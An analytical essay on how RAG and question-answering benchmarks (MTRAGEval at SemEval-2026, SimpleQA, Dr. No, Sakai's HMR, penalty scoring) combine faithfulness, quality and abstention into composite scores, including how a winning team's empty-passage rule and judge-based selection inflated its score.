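IBM's page defines the ranking score as "the harmonic mean of RL_F, RB_llm and RB_alg" but doesn't specify whether averaging over questions comes before or after taking the harmonic mean. The page lists example composites for nine models and the reference answers, in both Task B and Task C conditions. Katsis and colleagues published the component averages, rounded to two decimals, and taking the harmonic mean of each set reproduces all 20 composites, so the averaging comes first.

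MTRAGEval averages each component across answers before taking the harmonic mean, so the score penalises imbalance between the averages but not within individual answers. High faithfulness in one answer can therefore offset low faithfulness in another. Suppose there were just two components, and a system gave one answer that scored 0.9 and 0.3 and another that scored 0.3 and 0.9. Each answer has a harmonic mean of 0.45, but both component averages are 0.6, so the MTRAGEval method would give 0.6, with no penalty for imbalance.

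### The winning entry

RaguTeam (Bondarenko and colleagues) won Task B, ahead of 25 other teams, with an official composite score of 0.7827. The organisers' best baseline, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, scored 0.6390. The team had seven language models answer each question, including Gemini 3 Pro, GLM-4.6 and a 7-billion-parameter model of their own. GPT-4o-mini then rated each response for faithfulness, and the team submitted the highest-rated one.

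The organisers gave the entry 0.64 for RB_alg, 0.84 for RB_llm and 0.93 for RL_F. The harmonic mean of these rounded figures is 3/(1.563 + 1.190 + 1.075), or 0.784, which matches the official score to within rounding. The arithmetic mean would be 0.80, only about 0.02 higher.

The harmonic mean had more effect on the weights. The formula for effective weight, H²/(3x²), gives 0.50 for RB_alg, 0.29 for RB_llm and 0.24 for RL_F. RB_alg, which depends on matching the wording of the reference and the passages, therefore counted about twice as much as faithfulness (RL_F). Perfect faithfulness, a gain of 0.07, would have raised the composite from 0.784 to 0.799. The same gain in RB_alg would have raised it to 0.817.

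RaguTeam's faithfulness score needs careful interpretation, because the team chose its responses with a judge that measures much the same thing as RL_F. Any entrant could do this, since RL_F requires no reference answer. In the team's own tests on answerable questions, faithfulness was 0.998 when the judge chose among the seven responses and 0.922 when the choice was random. Bondarenko and colleagues say it is unclear whether such gains are real improvements or a partial leak of the evaluation into the system. The organisers' scores suggest some of each. Their average for the submitted answers to answerable questions is about 0.95, recomputed from figures that the team rounds to two decimals. That is lower than 0.998 but well above the 0.85 that Rosenthal and colleagues report for the human reference answers on MTRAG-UN. The comparison with the human answers is only rough, because the two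 sets of questions differ somewhat. Still, once a system's answers score as more faithful than human reference answers, further gains in RL_F may not mean much to a reader.

### Two entries in the full-pipeline task

Scores were lower in Task C, where systems had to find their own passages. The top entry scored 0.586, and Sifei came 15th of 29 teams with 0.5312, so about half the teams finished within about 0.06 of the top score. Even the reference answers score lower when the passages come from a search system. On MTRAG, their faithfulness falls from 0.86 with the annotators' passages to 0.67 with retrieved ones, presumably because the search sometimes misses the passage an annotator relied on. Their composite score falls to 0.81.

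The table shows RaguTeam's Task B entry alongside two Task C entries. The arithmetic means and effective weights are recomputed from the published components, which are reported to two decimal places for RaguTeam and four for the others.

| Entry | RB_alg | RB_llm | RL_F | Arithmetic mean | Official composite | Effective weights, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RaguTeam (Task B) | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.7827 | 0.50, 0.29, 0.24 |
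| Sifei (Task C) | 0.3841 | 0.5982 | 0.7286 | 0.57 | 0.5312 | 0.64, 0.26, 0.18 |
| H-RAG (Task C) | 0.2488 | 0.6508 | 0.2703 | 0.39 | 0.3241 | 0.57, 0.08, 0.48 |

The harmonic means recomputed for Sifei and H-RAG are 0.5312 and 0.3241, which match the official scores exactly. This is further evidence that the contest averaged over questions before taking the harmonic mean.

The LLM judges rated H-RAG higher than Sifei, but its composite was 0.21 lower. Two of H-RAG's components are below 0.3, so the third has little effect on the harmonic mean. If the judges had given H-RAG a perfect 1.0, its composite would have risen from 0.324 to only 0.344. If its faithfulness had matched Sifei's, the composite would have been 0.433. An arithmetic mean would have given H-RAG a higher score, 0.39, but still left it well behind Sifei.

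*H-RAG at SemEval-2026 Task 8* concludes from these figures that the system's main weakness was grounding in evidence, more than fluency. The faithfulness score of 0.27 supports that. The RB_alg score is weaker evidence because it measures the text of the response. The paper calls it "document relevance", as though it measured whether the search had found the right documents. RB_alg can be low because the search failed or because a good answer uses different words from the reference. Sifei's was only 0.38, even though that team's search system came third of 38 in Task A.

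### A gate is not a component

None of the three components measures abstention, which affects the composite only through the gate. A system that always abstains gets 1 on each of the 97 unanswerable questions and 0 on the other 332, so it averages 97/429, or 0.23, on every component. The composite is therefore also 0.23, as the arithmetic mean would be. The harmonic mean in *Dr. No* gives such a system 0, but MTRAGEval has no component on which always abstaining scores 0.

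The always-abstain score is the share of unanswerable questions, so it depends on how the test was assembled. MTRAG has 777 questions that are at least partially answerable and about 55 that are unanswerable, so a system that always abstained would score 0.07. The contest's organisers deliberately included more unanswerable questions, which tripled the always-abstain score.

The score also gives only a light penalty for never abstaining. A system that wrote perfect answers to all 332 answerable and partially answerable questions, but invented an answer whenever the documents didn't contain one, would get 332/429, or 0.77, on every component and on the composite. That is barely below the winner and far above the baseline. Real systems don't write perfect answers, so 0.77 is an upper limit for a system that never abstains, but it shows that a high harmonic mean doesn't rule out a complete failure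 to abstain.

The gate also gives a single decision to decline a large effect on the score. If RaguTeam had correctly declined one more unanswerable question, all three averages would have risen by 1/429, and the composite would have risen by 1.03/429, where 1.03 is the sum of the effective weights. Turning a completely unfaithful answer into a completely faithful one raises only RL_F directly and would have added 0.24/429 to the composite, less than a quarter as much.

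### The empty-passage shortcut

RaguTeam correctly declined all 97 unanswerable questions, so it had none left to decline. Bondarenko and colleagues explain that every unanswerable question in Task B came with an empty list of passages, so the team added a rule that replaced the system's output with "I don't have an answer" whenever the list was empty. The rule didn't use the text of the questions, yet it earned full marks on all three components for all 97.

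The shortcut follows from how the benchmark was made. A question is unanswerable in MTRAG-UN if the annotator could find no relevant passages, and Task B supplies only the passages that the annotator marked as relevant. Katsis and colleagues had already described this set-up for MTRAG in 2025, so any team could have noticed it. The rule would rarely help in a real product, because a search system nearly always returns some passages. Task B didn't test the difficult part of abstention, which is recognising that plausible passages don't answer the question.

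Bondarenko and colleagues also published the organisers' scores for the responses chosen from each model. Combining these by question type gives the following averages. They cover 424 of the 429 questions because the team left out five responses from rarely chosen models. The published scores used to calculate them have two decimals.

| Question type | Questions covered | RB_alg | RB_llm | RL_F | Harmonic mean |
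|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 282 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Partially answerable | 45 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Unanswerable | 97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Subtracting 97 from each component's total and dividing by the remaining 332 gives the winner's component scores without the 97 questions. For RB_alg this is (429 × 0.64 − 97)/332, or 0.53. The other two components become 0.79 and 0.91, and the composite falls from 0.78 to 0.71. Since the official components are rounded to two decimals, the true composite could be from 0.70 to 0.72.

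Besides removing the questions, we can measure the shortcut by estimating how the system would have scored if it had relied on a language model to decline. Models often answer even when they have no passages. Bondarenko and colleagues found that Claude 4.5 Haiku declined 79% of these questions, their own small model 54%, and Qwen2.5-32B only 24%. With Haiku's rate in place of the rule, and everything else the same, RaguTeam's composite would have been about 0.74. With Qwen's rate, it would have been about 0.61, which is below the baseline.

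It is harder to determine how much of the 14-point lead over the baseline came from the rule, because the report gives only a composite for gpt-oss-120b. If that model had answered the other 332 questions as well as RaguTeam did but declined only 37 of the 97 unanswerable ones, its composite would have been 0.64, which is its actual score. The rule could therefore account for the whole lead, but it probably doesn't, because Rosenthal and colleagues found that the GPT-OSS models were comparatively good at declining unanswerable questions on MTRAG-UN. If gpt-oss-120b declined most of the 97, RaguTeam must also have written better answers.

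Bondarenko and colleagues deny that their result was largely due to the shortcut. On the 285 answerable questions alone, they report a composite of 0.785 for the full set of seven models and 0.782 for the best single model, GLM-4.6, and say that this "directly" refutes the charge. A lead of 0.003 is weak evidence for a direct refutation. The figures also appear to come from the team's own judge, GPT-4o-mini, since the organisers' scores for almost the same answers give 0.74. If so, the judge that picked the ensemble's answers also graded them, which would favour the ensemble over GLM-4.6.

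The comparison tests whether seven models are better than one on answerable questions, and shows almost no difference. It doesn't test whether RaguTeam would have kept its lead over the baseline or the other teams without the fixed rule. Bondarenko and colleagues credit the ensemble's advantage over every single model across all question types to its results on answerable and unanswerable questions, and the rule produced every reply to the unanswerable ones.

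They recommend that future contests attach irrelevant passages to unanswerable questions. Task C already comes close to this, because each system uses whatever passages its own search returns.

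## How else can abstention enter the score, and when does guessing pay?

MTRAGEval's gate gives a system that always abstains a score equal to the share of unanswerable questions. Other evaluators measure abstention as a separate component, ask systems how confident they are, or penalize wrong answers. Each choice implies a threshold, the probability of being right above which answering raises the expected score. Some thresholds are very low, and some depend on how well the system is already doing.

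### Accuracy on answerable and unanswerable questions

The harmonic mean in *Dr. No* combines a, the accuracy on answerable questions, with u, the accuracy on unanswerable ones. A system that always abstains scores 0, and so does one that always answers, regardless of how many of the test's questions are unanswerable.

Between these extremes, more abstention can raise or lower the score. Suppose a more cautious prompt lowers a by a small amount Δa and raises u by Δu. Because the effective weight of each accuracy is proportional to 1 divided by its square, the prompt raises the score if

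Δu/u² > Δa/a²

At a = 0.75 and u = 0.60, a system must gain at least 0.64 points on unanswerable questions for each point it loses on answerable ones. At a = 0.45 and u = 0.90, it must gain at least four. For large changes, replacing a² with the product of the old and new values of a, and u² with the product of the old and new values of u, makes the test exact.

*Dr. No* reports a large change of this kind for LLaVA 1.6 Mistral 7B, a model that answers questions about images. The test was UNK-VQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with "Unanswerable" among the options. The researchers tried a prompt that encouraged the model to abstain. They also tried their own method, steering, which adjusts a few of the model's internal features linked to abstaining or answering. The arithmetic means below are recomputed from percentages with one decimal.

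| Method | Answerable | Unanswerable | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 37.5 | 33.2 | 35.4 | 35.2 |
| Abstention prompt | 6.1 | 93.8 | 50.0 | 11.5 |
| Steering | 31.5 | 50.3 | 40.9 | 38.7 |

The prompt made the model abstain almost always, and the arithmetic mean would have ranked it first. In the exact form of the test, the loss is 31.4/(37.5 × 6.1), or 0.137, and the gain is only 60.6/(33.2 × 93.8), or 0.019, so the harmonic mean falls steeply. Steering lost 6.0 points and gained 17.1, and it passes the test because its gain term is twice its loss term.

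An abstention prompt can also raise the harmonic mean. On mathematical questions, it lowered the score of a small language model, Qwen3.5-2B, from 71.3% to 67.5% on answerable questions but raised it from 71.0% to 82.4% on unanswerable ones. The harmonic mean of the two rose from 71.1 to 74.2.

A system facing a single question usually can't be sure whether the question is answerable. Let p be the chance that it is answerable and the system's answer is right, and r the chance that it is unanswerable. If the test has Nₐ answerable and Nᵤ unanswerable questions, answering adds p/Nₐ to a on average, and declining adds r/Nᵤ to u. Answering therefore pays, to a close approximation, when

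p/r > (Nₐ/Nᵤ) × (a/u)²

With 80 answerable questions at 0.75 accuracy and 20 unanswerable ones at 0.60, the right-hand side is 6.25. If the system estimates a 10% chance that a question is unanswerable, it should answer only if its chance of being right is above 62.5%. If the documents are certain to contain an answer, r is 0 and even an unlikely guess raises the expected score, because answerable accuracy gives no credit for either a wrong answer or an abstention.

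A system can also score fairly well by declining at random, even though always answering and always declining both score 0. Suppose a system would get every answerable question right but can't tell which questions are answerable. If it declines half of all questions at random, its accuracy is 0.5 on both answerable and unanswerable questions, and the harmonic mean is also 0.5. If it would get only 80% of the answerable questions right, its best policy is to decline 47% of all questions at random, which yields 0.45. A score between 0.4 and 0.5 is therefore weak evidence that a system recognises unanswerable questions.

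### Scoring questions in pairs

MM-UPD, another image benchmark in *Dr. No*, gives random abstention a lower score. It pairs each solvable question with an unsolvable version, made for instance by deleting the correct option. Its main measure, dual accuracy, is the share of pairs in which the model answers the solvable question correctly and abstains on the other. A system that always abstains or always answers still gets 0, but the one that declines half its questions at random now gets only 0.25.

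The harmonic mean doesn't measure how often a model gets both questions in a pair right. Two models that each answer 60% of solvable questions and 60% of unsolvable ones correctly have the same harmonic mean, 0.6, but their dual accuracies could range from 20% to 60%.

The harmonic mean and dual accuracy can also rank methods differently. On the questions with the correct option deleted, LLaVA with the abstention prompt got 75.7% of the solvable versions and 56.1% of the unsolvable ones right. A second method, which samples several answers and abstains if they differ too much in meaning, got 68.1% and 66.8%. The second method has the higher harmonic mean, 67.4 to 64.4 (recomputed from percentages with one decimal), but a slightly lower dual accuracy, 36.9% to 37.7%.

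I would not rely on such a small gap, because some of the published figures don't fit together. On questions where none of the options makes sense, the paper reports that the unmodified model scored 78.8% on solvable versions and 65.3% on unsolvable ones, with a dual accuracy of 37.2%. If all three figures came from the same pairs under the same rules, dual accuracy would be at least 78.8 + 65.3 − 100, or 44.1%.

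A RAG evaluator could build pairs by asking the same question twice, once with the passage that answers it and once with that passage replaced by a related one that doesn't. This would test whether a system can recognize that a related passage doesn't answer the question, which Task B's empty passage lists didn't test.

### SimpleQA's F-score

SimpleQA consists of 4,326 short questions with one indisputable answer each, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. Models answer from memory, without passages. Every question has an answer, so declining is never correct, but it is better than answering wrongly. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) describes the ideal model as one that answers as many questions as possible while minimizing wrong answers.

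Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, have an LLM judge mark each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Hedging doesn't protect a wrong answer: a response that contradicts the reference counts as incorrect even if the model adds that it isn't sure. The F-score is the harmonic mean of two shares, the correct answers among all questions and the correct answers among those attempted. With c correct answers, i incorrect ones and n questions not attempted,

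F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)

A wrong answer adds 2 to the denominator and a declined question adds 1, so declining lowers the score about half as much as being wrong. A system that always abstains scores 0. A system that always answers has the same value for both shares, so its F-score equals its accuracy. Unlike the score in *Dr. No*, this one has no special penalty for never declining.

Wei and colleagues give an example of how mildly the F-score penalizes errors. A model that answers every question and gets 30% right has an F-score of 30%. A model that is right on 80% of its attempts gets the same score if it answers about 19% of all questions correctly. The first model answers 70% of the questions wrong, while the second answers only about 5% wrong.

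To find when a guess pays, write D for the denominator while the system declines the question, so that F = 2c/D. If it guesses instead, n falls by 1 and either c or i rises by 1. The denominator becomes D + 1 in both cases. The numerator rises by 2 if the guess is right, which has probability p, so the expected new score is (2c + 2p)/(D + 1). This is higher than 2c/D when 2pD > 2c, or

p > c/D = F/2

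The result is exact because the denominator is the same whether the guess is right or wrong. It also holds for a batch of guesses, with p as their average chance of being right.

A system that gets 40 questions right and 40 wrong and declines 20 has an F-score of 80/180, or 0.44, so a guess raises its expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 22%. If the system guesses on all 20 and gets 5 right, it has 45 right and 55 wrong. Its F-score rises slightly to 0.45, even though three quarters of the extra answers are false.

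Wei and colleagues give a different threshold. They warn that, for a model whose performance is below 50%, guessing always makes sense when it is at least 50% sure, and they prove in their appendix that a guess with a chance above one half is worth making whatever c, i and n are. This is true because F/2 is at most one half. But a chance that high is necessary only in the limiting case of a nearly perfect model, and a much smaller one would be enough for every model in the paper. The best of them, OpenAI's o1-preview, had an F-score of 44.8%, so guesses with a 23% chance of being right would have raised it.

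The threshold is lowest for the weakest models. Inspect Evals' *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified*, the documentation for an open-source version of the test, reports a September 2025 run of GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model. The model attempted 42.2% of the questions and got 10.8% of all questions right. Its F-score was 15.2%, so its threshold was half that, 7.6%. If it had also guessed on the questions it declined and got one in ten of them right, its F-score would have risen to 16.6%, but its wrong answers would have risen from 31% of all questions to 83%.

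### Asking models to guess

That run used *SimpleQA Verified*, Google's revision of the benchmark. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut the 4,326 questions to 1,000, corrected some answers and removed near-duplicates, including most of the 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They also rewrote the judge's instructions but kept the F-score. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest F-score in their first results, 55.6%, which puts its threshold at 28%.

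Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests of models, uses the same 1,000 questions but reports plain accuracy. Its *SimpleQA Verified* page gives interpretability as the reason. Plain accuracy counts a declined question the same as a wrong answer, so the threshold is zero and any guess that might be right raises the expected score.

This is a problem when some models decline far more often than others. Given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 64%, against 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Haiku's accuracy therefore could not exceed 18%, even if it could have answered more questions correctly. In August 2026, Epoch AI responded by adding an instruction that starts, "This is a guessing game, not a test", and states that wrong answers carry no penalty. It chose the wording by comparing nine candidates on 12 models, and it withdrew the earlier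 scores. Across the models it retested, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%.

This seems to me the better procedure for comparing what models can recall. Every model is given the rule and nearly always answers, so differences in caution no longer look like differences in knowledge. But Wei and colleagues also wanted to test whether models "know what they know", and accuracy under an instruction to guess can't measure that. A RAG developer who has to decide when a system should decline would learn little from that accuracy score.

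### Scoring stated confidence

An evaluator can also ask for a confidence score with every answer and leave the decision to decline until later. Sakai, in *Evaluating System Responses Based On Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, proposes the Harmonic Mean of Rewards (HMR) for this purpose. It has two components:

- R_O, the reward for avoiding overconfidence, is 1 minus the average confidence on incorrect answers.
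- R_U, the reward for avoiding underconfidence, is the average confidence on correct answers.

In Sakai's example, a system answers nine questions. Its seven correct answers have confidences of 0.4, 0.4, 0.6, 0.6, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, so R_U is 0.629. Its two incorrect answers have confidences of 0.4 and 0.6, so R_O is 0.5. The HMR is 0.557.

Sakai argues for HMR on the grounds that standard measures of calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, can improve when a system becomes more confident in a wrong answer. Expected calibration error groups answers by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. In the example, the three least confident answers all have a confidence of 0.4 and two of them are right, so the group is underconfident on average. Raising the wrong answer's confidence to 0.6 brings the group's average confidence closer to its accuracy,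 and the calibration error improves from 0.178 to 0.156. HMR falls from 0.557 to 0.489, as it should if false confidence counts against a system. Sakai proves that HMR never rises when confidence in a wrong answer goes up or confidence in a right answer goes down.

HMR doesn't include accuracy, however, so a system with no correct answers can get a perfect score. Sakai sets R_U to 1 for such a system because it had no chance to be underconfident. If it answers every question wrongly with zero confidence, it therefore gets 1 on both components. An always-abstain system would get the same result if the evaluator treated "I don't know" as a wrong answer with zero confidence. A system that answers everything with full confidence gets 0 unless all its answers are right.

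A system can also get a respectable HMR of 0.5 without distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. If it states a confidence of 0.5 every time, it gets 0.5 on both components, provided it is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. A system whose stated confidence is accurate can score lower. Suppose it gives 100 answers, half with a 90% chance of being right and half with a 70% chance, and states those chances as its confidence. It gets 80 right and 20 wrong. Its average confidence is 0.81 on the right answers and 0.75 on the wrong ones, so R_U is 0.81, R_O is only 0.25 and HMR is 0.38. If it stated full confidence in the first half and none in the second, R_U would be 0.56, R_O would be 0.75 and HMR would be 0.64.

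Exaggerating confidence can raise the score because each component is an average of the stated confidences. If raising a confidence slightly improves the score, raising it to the maximum usually improves it more. When the two components are about equal, the best policy is to state full confidence in every answer that is more likely to be right than the system's average answer, and zero confidence in the rest. HMR thus measures how sharply a system separates its better answers from its worse ones. That is useful for deciding which answers to withhold, but a user who reads "70%" as a probability also needs calibration. Sakai doesn't propose HMR as a replacement for calibration measures in every task.

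*Evaluating the Modesty of RAG Systems at the NTCIR-19 R2C2 Task*, by Sakai, Tao and colleagues, describes a shared task that is now trying this approach. Systems answer questions about films from a collection of Wikipedia and Star Wars fan-encyclopedia articles, and they give each answer a confidence from 0 to 100 and a list of supporting facts. The organisers report accuracy as well as HMR, and the accuracy score would reveal a system that is always wrong and never confident. They have not settled how to score "I don't know", and they left out questions with false premises, where declining would be the right response. The task is due to conclude at a conference in Tokyo on 8–10 December 2026.

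### A stated penalty for wrong answers

The thresholds so far come out of the formulas. An evaluator can instead choose a threshold and work out the scoring rule from it. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, a declined question 0 and a wrong answer −k. An answer with probability p of being right earns p − k(1 − p) on average, which is above zero when p > k/(1 + k). Setting this threshold equal to a chosen confidence t gives

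k = t/(1 − t)

For a threshold of 50% the penalty is 1 point, for 75% it is 3, and for 90% it is 9. (In the 2025 paper version of *Why language models hallucinate*, the researchers from OpenAI and Georgia Tech print a penalty of 2 for 75%, but their own formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.)

With a fixed penalty for wrong answers, the threshold for guessing is the same for every system and every mix of questions. The system with 40 right, 40 wrong and 20 declined gains from guessing under the F-score when its chance of being right is above 22%, but with a penalty of 1 that chance must be above 50%. The rule also handles unanswerable questions without a separate component, since any answer to one is wrong and incurs the penalty. To decide whether to answer, a RAG system only has to estimate the chance that its answer will count as right, whether the risk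 comes from a missing passage or a misread one.

A model that always abstains scores 0, which can be high compared with other models' scores. The table applies two penalties to some of Wei and colleagues' SimpleQA results. The last two columns show points per 100 questions, recomputed from percentages given to one decimal place.

| Model | Correct | Declined | Wrong | F-score | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 9 |
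|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 9.2 | 48.1 | 44.8 | −5.4 | −390.2 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 1.0 | 60.8 | 38.4 | −22.6 | −509.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 35.0 | 36.1 | 35.0 | −7.2 | −296.0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7 | 75.0 | 19.3 | 9.2 | −13.6 | −168.0 |
| Always-abstain system | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even with a penalty of 1, the always-abstain system beats all four models, because each gave more wrong answers than right ones. With a penalty of 9, Claude 3 Sonnet beats the other three models mainly because it answered the fewest questions. Some users would want this ranking, because if a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, a model that is wrong on half the questions is worse than no model. But the comparison is harsh on models that were not told about the penalty and so had no reason to decline more often.

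The OpenAI paper proposes to meet this objection by stating the rule in the prompt. Each question would include the penalty for a mistake and an instruction to answer only if the model is more than t confident. The paper cites exams that have worked this way, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, where candidates knew the marking scheme and could decide when to guess. If the penalty is unstated, a cautious model would win at a high threshold and a bold one at a low threshold, whereas stating it means a single model could be best at every threshold by adjusting its behaviour. An evaluator can then run the same questions at several thresholds and check whether the model declines more as the penalty grows.

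The paper also proposes adding the penalty to the main benchmarks, not only to specialist tests of hallucination. Of the ten popular benchmarks it reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its rubric could still rank an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contained a falsehood. A developer whose model does well on one hallucination test but loses points for abstaining on nine others still has a reason to train it to guess. The paper notes that RAG doesn't remove this incentive, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess whenever the search fails to produce a confident answer.

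The difficulty is choosing t. Wei and colleagues suggest a fixed penalty to close the F-score's loophole, but concede that its size is somewhat arbitrary. The OpenAI paper says that the ideal penalty might reflect the likely harm of an error, but that this varies too much between problems and users to be practical. *Report on the 1st Workshop on Beyond Relevance-Based EValuation of RAG Systems* (Sakai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) records a suggestion that systems for law, finance and medicine should state how serious the consequences of a wrong answer would be, separately from how likely the answer is to be wrong. An evaluator with such ratings could use a higher t for a question about drug doses than for one about opening hours.

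The arbitrariness of a stated penalty is a weak reason to prefer the F-score, because the F-score also sets a threshold for guessing. That threshold is 7.6% for GPT-5 nano and 28% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nobody chose these as the right levels of caution, and it is hard to think of a reason why the weaker model should guess more freely. When the penalty is stated, people can at least debate its value.

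A more serious limitation for RAG is that the rule requires each answer to be marked right or wrong. A long answer may contain nine supported claims and one invented claim, and the OpenAI paper acknowledges that its three categories don't distinguish large errors from small ones. An evaluator could apply the penalty to each claim, but would then have to decide how much credit to give for claims the user didn't ask for.

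Penalty scores can also be negative, so they can't go straight into a harmonic mean. Adding k and dividing by 1 + k puts them on a scale from 0 to 1 without changing their order. A correct answer then scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and a declined question k/(1 + k), which equals t. A 9-point penalty for an error is therefore equivalent to giving 0.9 for "I don't know", and a system that always abstains would get 0.9 on that component. Its composite score will be low only if at least one other component, such as answerable accuracy, is low when the system declines everything.

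## What does a single harmonic mean hide?

Suppose system A scores 0.90 on faithfulness and 0.60 on answer quality, and system B scores 0.60 and 0.90. Both have a harmonic mean of 0.72, as would a system that scored 0.72 on both components. Nearly everything A writes is supported by the passages, but its answers leave out much of what the user asked for. B's answers are fuller, but two in five of its claims have no support.

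### Systems with opposite faults

The harmonic mean does put a floor under the weakest component. If n components have a harmonic mean of H, none of them can be lower than

H / (n − (n − 1)H)

RaguTeam's winning score of 0.7827 on three components therefore guarantees only that none was below about 0.55.

Real systems with nearly equal harmonic means can also have different component scores. Bondarenko and colleagues tested the seven models in their ensemble separately and published these scores to two decimals. One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every component and better on at least one. The last column lists the models that dominate each one, based on the rounded scores.

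| Model | RB_alg | RB_llm | RL_F | Composite | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.75 | None |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.74 | None |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.73 | GLM-4.6, Gemini 3 Pro |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.72 | None |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.71 | GLM-4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.61 | Five models |
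| Meno-Lite-0.1 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.59 | Five models |

Qwen3-235B and Claude 4.5 Haiku are a point apart on the composite. But the LLM judge rated Qwen3's answers nine points higher, while Haiku's were closer to the wording of the references and passages. Someone who cares about the judge's ratings and not about wording would see a clear difference between the two models.

Printing the components next to the composite, as this table does, reveals such differences but leaves readers to weigh them.

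An evaluator can also set a minimum for one component and rank by another. If systems need at least 0.85 for RL_F and are ranked by the judge's rating, Qwen3-235B moves from fourth place to first. This rule suits a user who knows how much unsupported text is tolerable but not how many points of quality a point of faithfulness is worth. Its weakness is the sharp cutoff. Haiku, at 0.84, is excluded, and a minimum of 0.88 would also exclude Qwen3 and put GLM-4.6 first. Differences that small may be due to chance, so the evaluator should choose the minimum based on the intended use, before seeing the results.

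A third option is to list only the systems that no other system dominates, which are GLM-4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-235B. This requires no weights, and the choice between the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic mean doesn't matter, because a dominated system can't beat the system that dominates it under any of them. Rescaling a component doesn't change the list either, as long as higher scores stay higher. Rounding can change it, though, because Llama ties on RB_alg with both of the models that dominate it and might be slightly ahead of them in the unrounded scores.

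The list doesn't pick a winner, and it gets longer as the evaluator adds components. If the components were unrelated, about four of 26 entries would be undominated with two components, and about eight with three. Real components tend to rise and fall together, which shortens the list. A more serious problem is that extreme systems stay on the list. A program that copies out a passage regardless of the question has perfect faithfulness, so only another system with perfect faithfulness could dominate it. An evaluator using this method therefore also needs to set minimum scores.

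### The mix of questions

A composite score for a whole test also depends on the test's mix of question types. In Bondarenko and colleagues' breakdown, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-32B both score 0.78 on answerable questions. On unanswerable questions, where the score is the share a model declined, Haiku scores 0.79 and Qwen2.5-32B scores 0.24. Meno-Lite-0.1, the team's small model, scores 0.68 on answerable questions and 0.54 on unanswerable ones.

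If s is the share of unanswerable questions, a model's total is approximately

(1 − s) × (answerable score) + s × (unanswerable score)

This is approximate because MTRAGEval averages the components before combining them, but the error should be around 0.01 or less here. The table applies the formula to the published scores, which have two or three decimals, and leaves out partially answerable questions.

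| Share of unanswerable questions | Claude 4.5 Haiku | Qwen2.5-32B | Meno-Lite-0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 7%, as in MTRAG | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 23%, as in the contest ranking | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.61 |

Haiku's total hardly changes as the share of unanswerable questions rises, because it does about equally well on both types. Qwen2.5-32B loses more than half a point for each percentage point increase in that share. It ties with Haiku on a test with no unanswerable questions and trails by 28 points when they make up half the test. Meno-Lite overtakes Qwen at a share of about 25%, just above the contest's 23%, so the order of these two models depends on a proportion that the organisers chose when they assembled the test.

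The remedy is to publish the score for each question type along with the number of questions. A company can then estimate from its own records how often its documents lack an answer and put that share into the formula. Qwen2.5-32B may be as good a choice as Haiku if nearly every question has an answer in the documents, but it is a poor choice if a third of them don't. The harmonic mean of the two scores, as in *Dr. No*, is 0.79 for Haiku and 0.36 for Qwen2.5-32B whatever the mix of questions, though it also gives abstention the same weight for every user.

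A total score may leave out some question types. On the 78 underspecified questions, where the system should ask what the user means, Qwen3-235B scored 0.57 and the other models in the breakdown scored between 0.32 and 0.37. Bondarenko and colleagues think Qwen3 probably asks for clarification more readily. The contest ranking excluded these questions, so Qwen3's higher score on them would not have helped an entry built on it.

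#### Totals that cover different questions

The breakdown by question type also casts doubt on some comparisons in RaguTeam's report. By the team's judge, the ensemble has a composite score of 0.819, and GLM-4.6, the best single model, has 0.748. Bondarenko and colleagues take this gap as evidence that choosing among seven models adds value. But the two scores differ by less than 0.01 on answerable questions, and both totals appear to include full marks on unanswerable ones because of RaguTeam's rule for empty passage lists. The remaining question types can't account for a gap of 0.07.

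The likely explanation is that the two totals cover different questions. Weighting GLM-4.6's scores by the number of questions of each type gives 0.74 if the underspecified questions count, close to the published 0.748. Without them it gives 0.81, close to the ensemble's 0.819. So the ensemble's total seems to leave out the hardest type, as the contest ranking did, while GLM-4.6's includes it. On the same questions, the lead would shrink to about 0.01 or less. (These figures are recomputed from scores with two or three decimals.)

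The single models' totals don't seem comparable with each other either. Bondarenko and colleagues say that in most of their tests they didn't run the models on questions with no passages. GLM-4.6's total adds up only if it received full marks on all 97 of those questions. The totals for Haiku, Qwen2.5-32B and Meno-Lite add up only if each model was graded on its own replies. Qwen3-235B's total is too low for it to have received full marks on the 97 questions, and its score on them isn't published.

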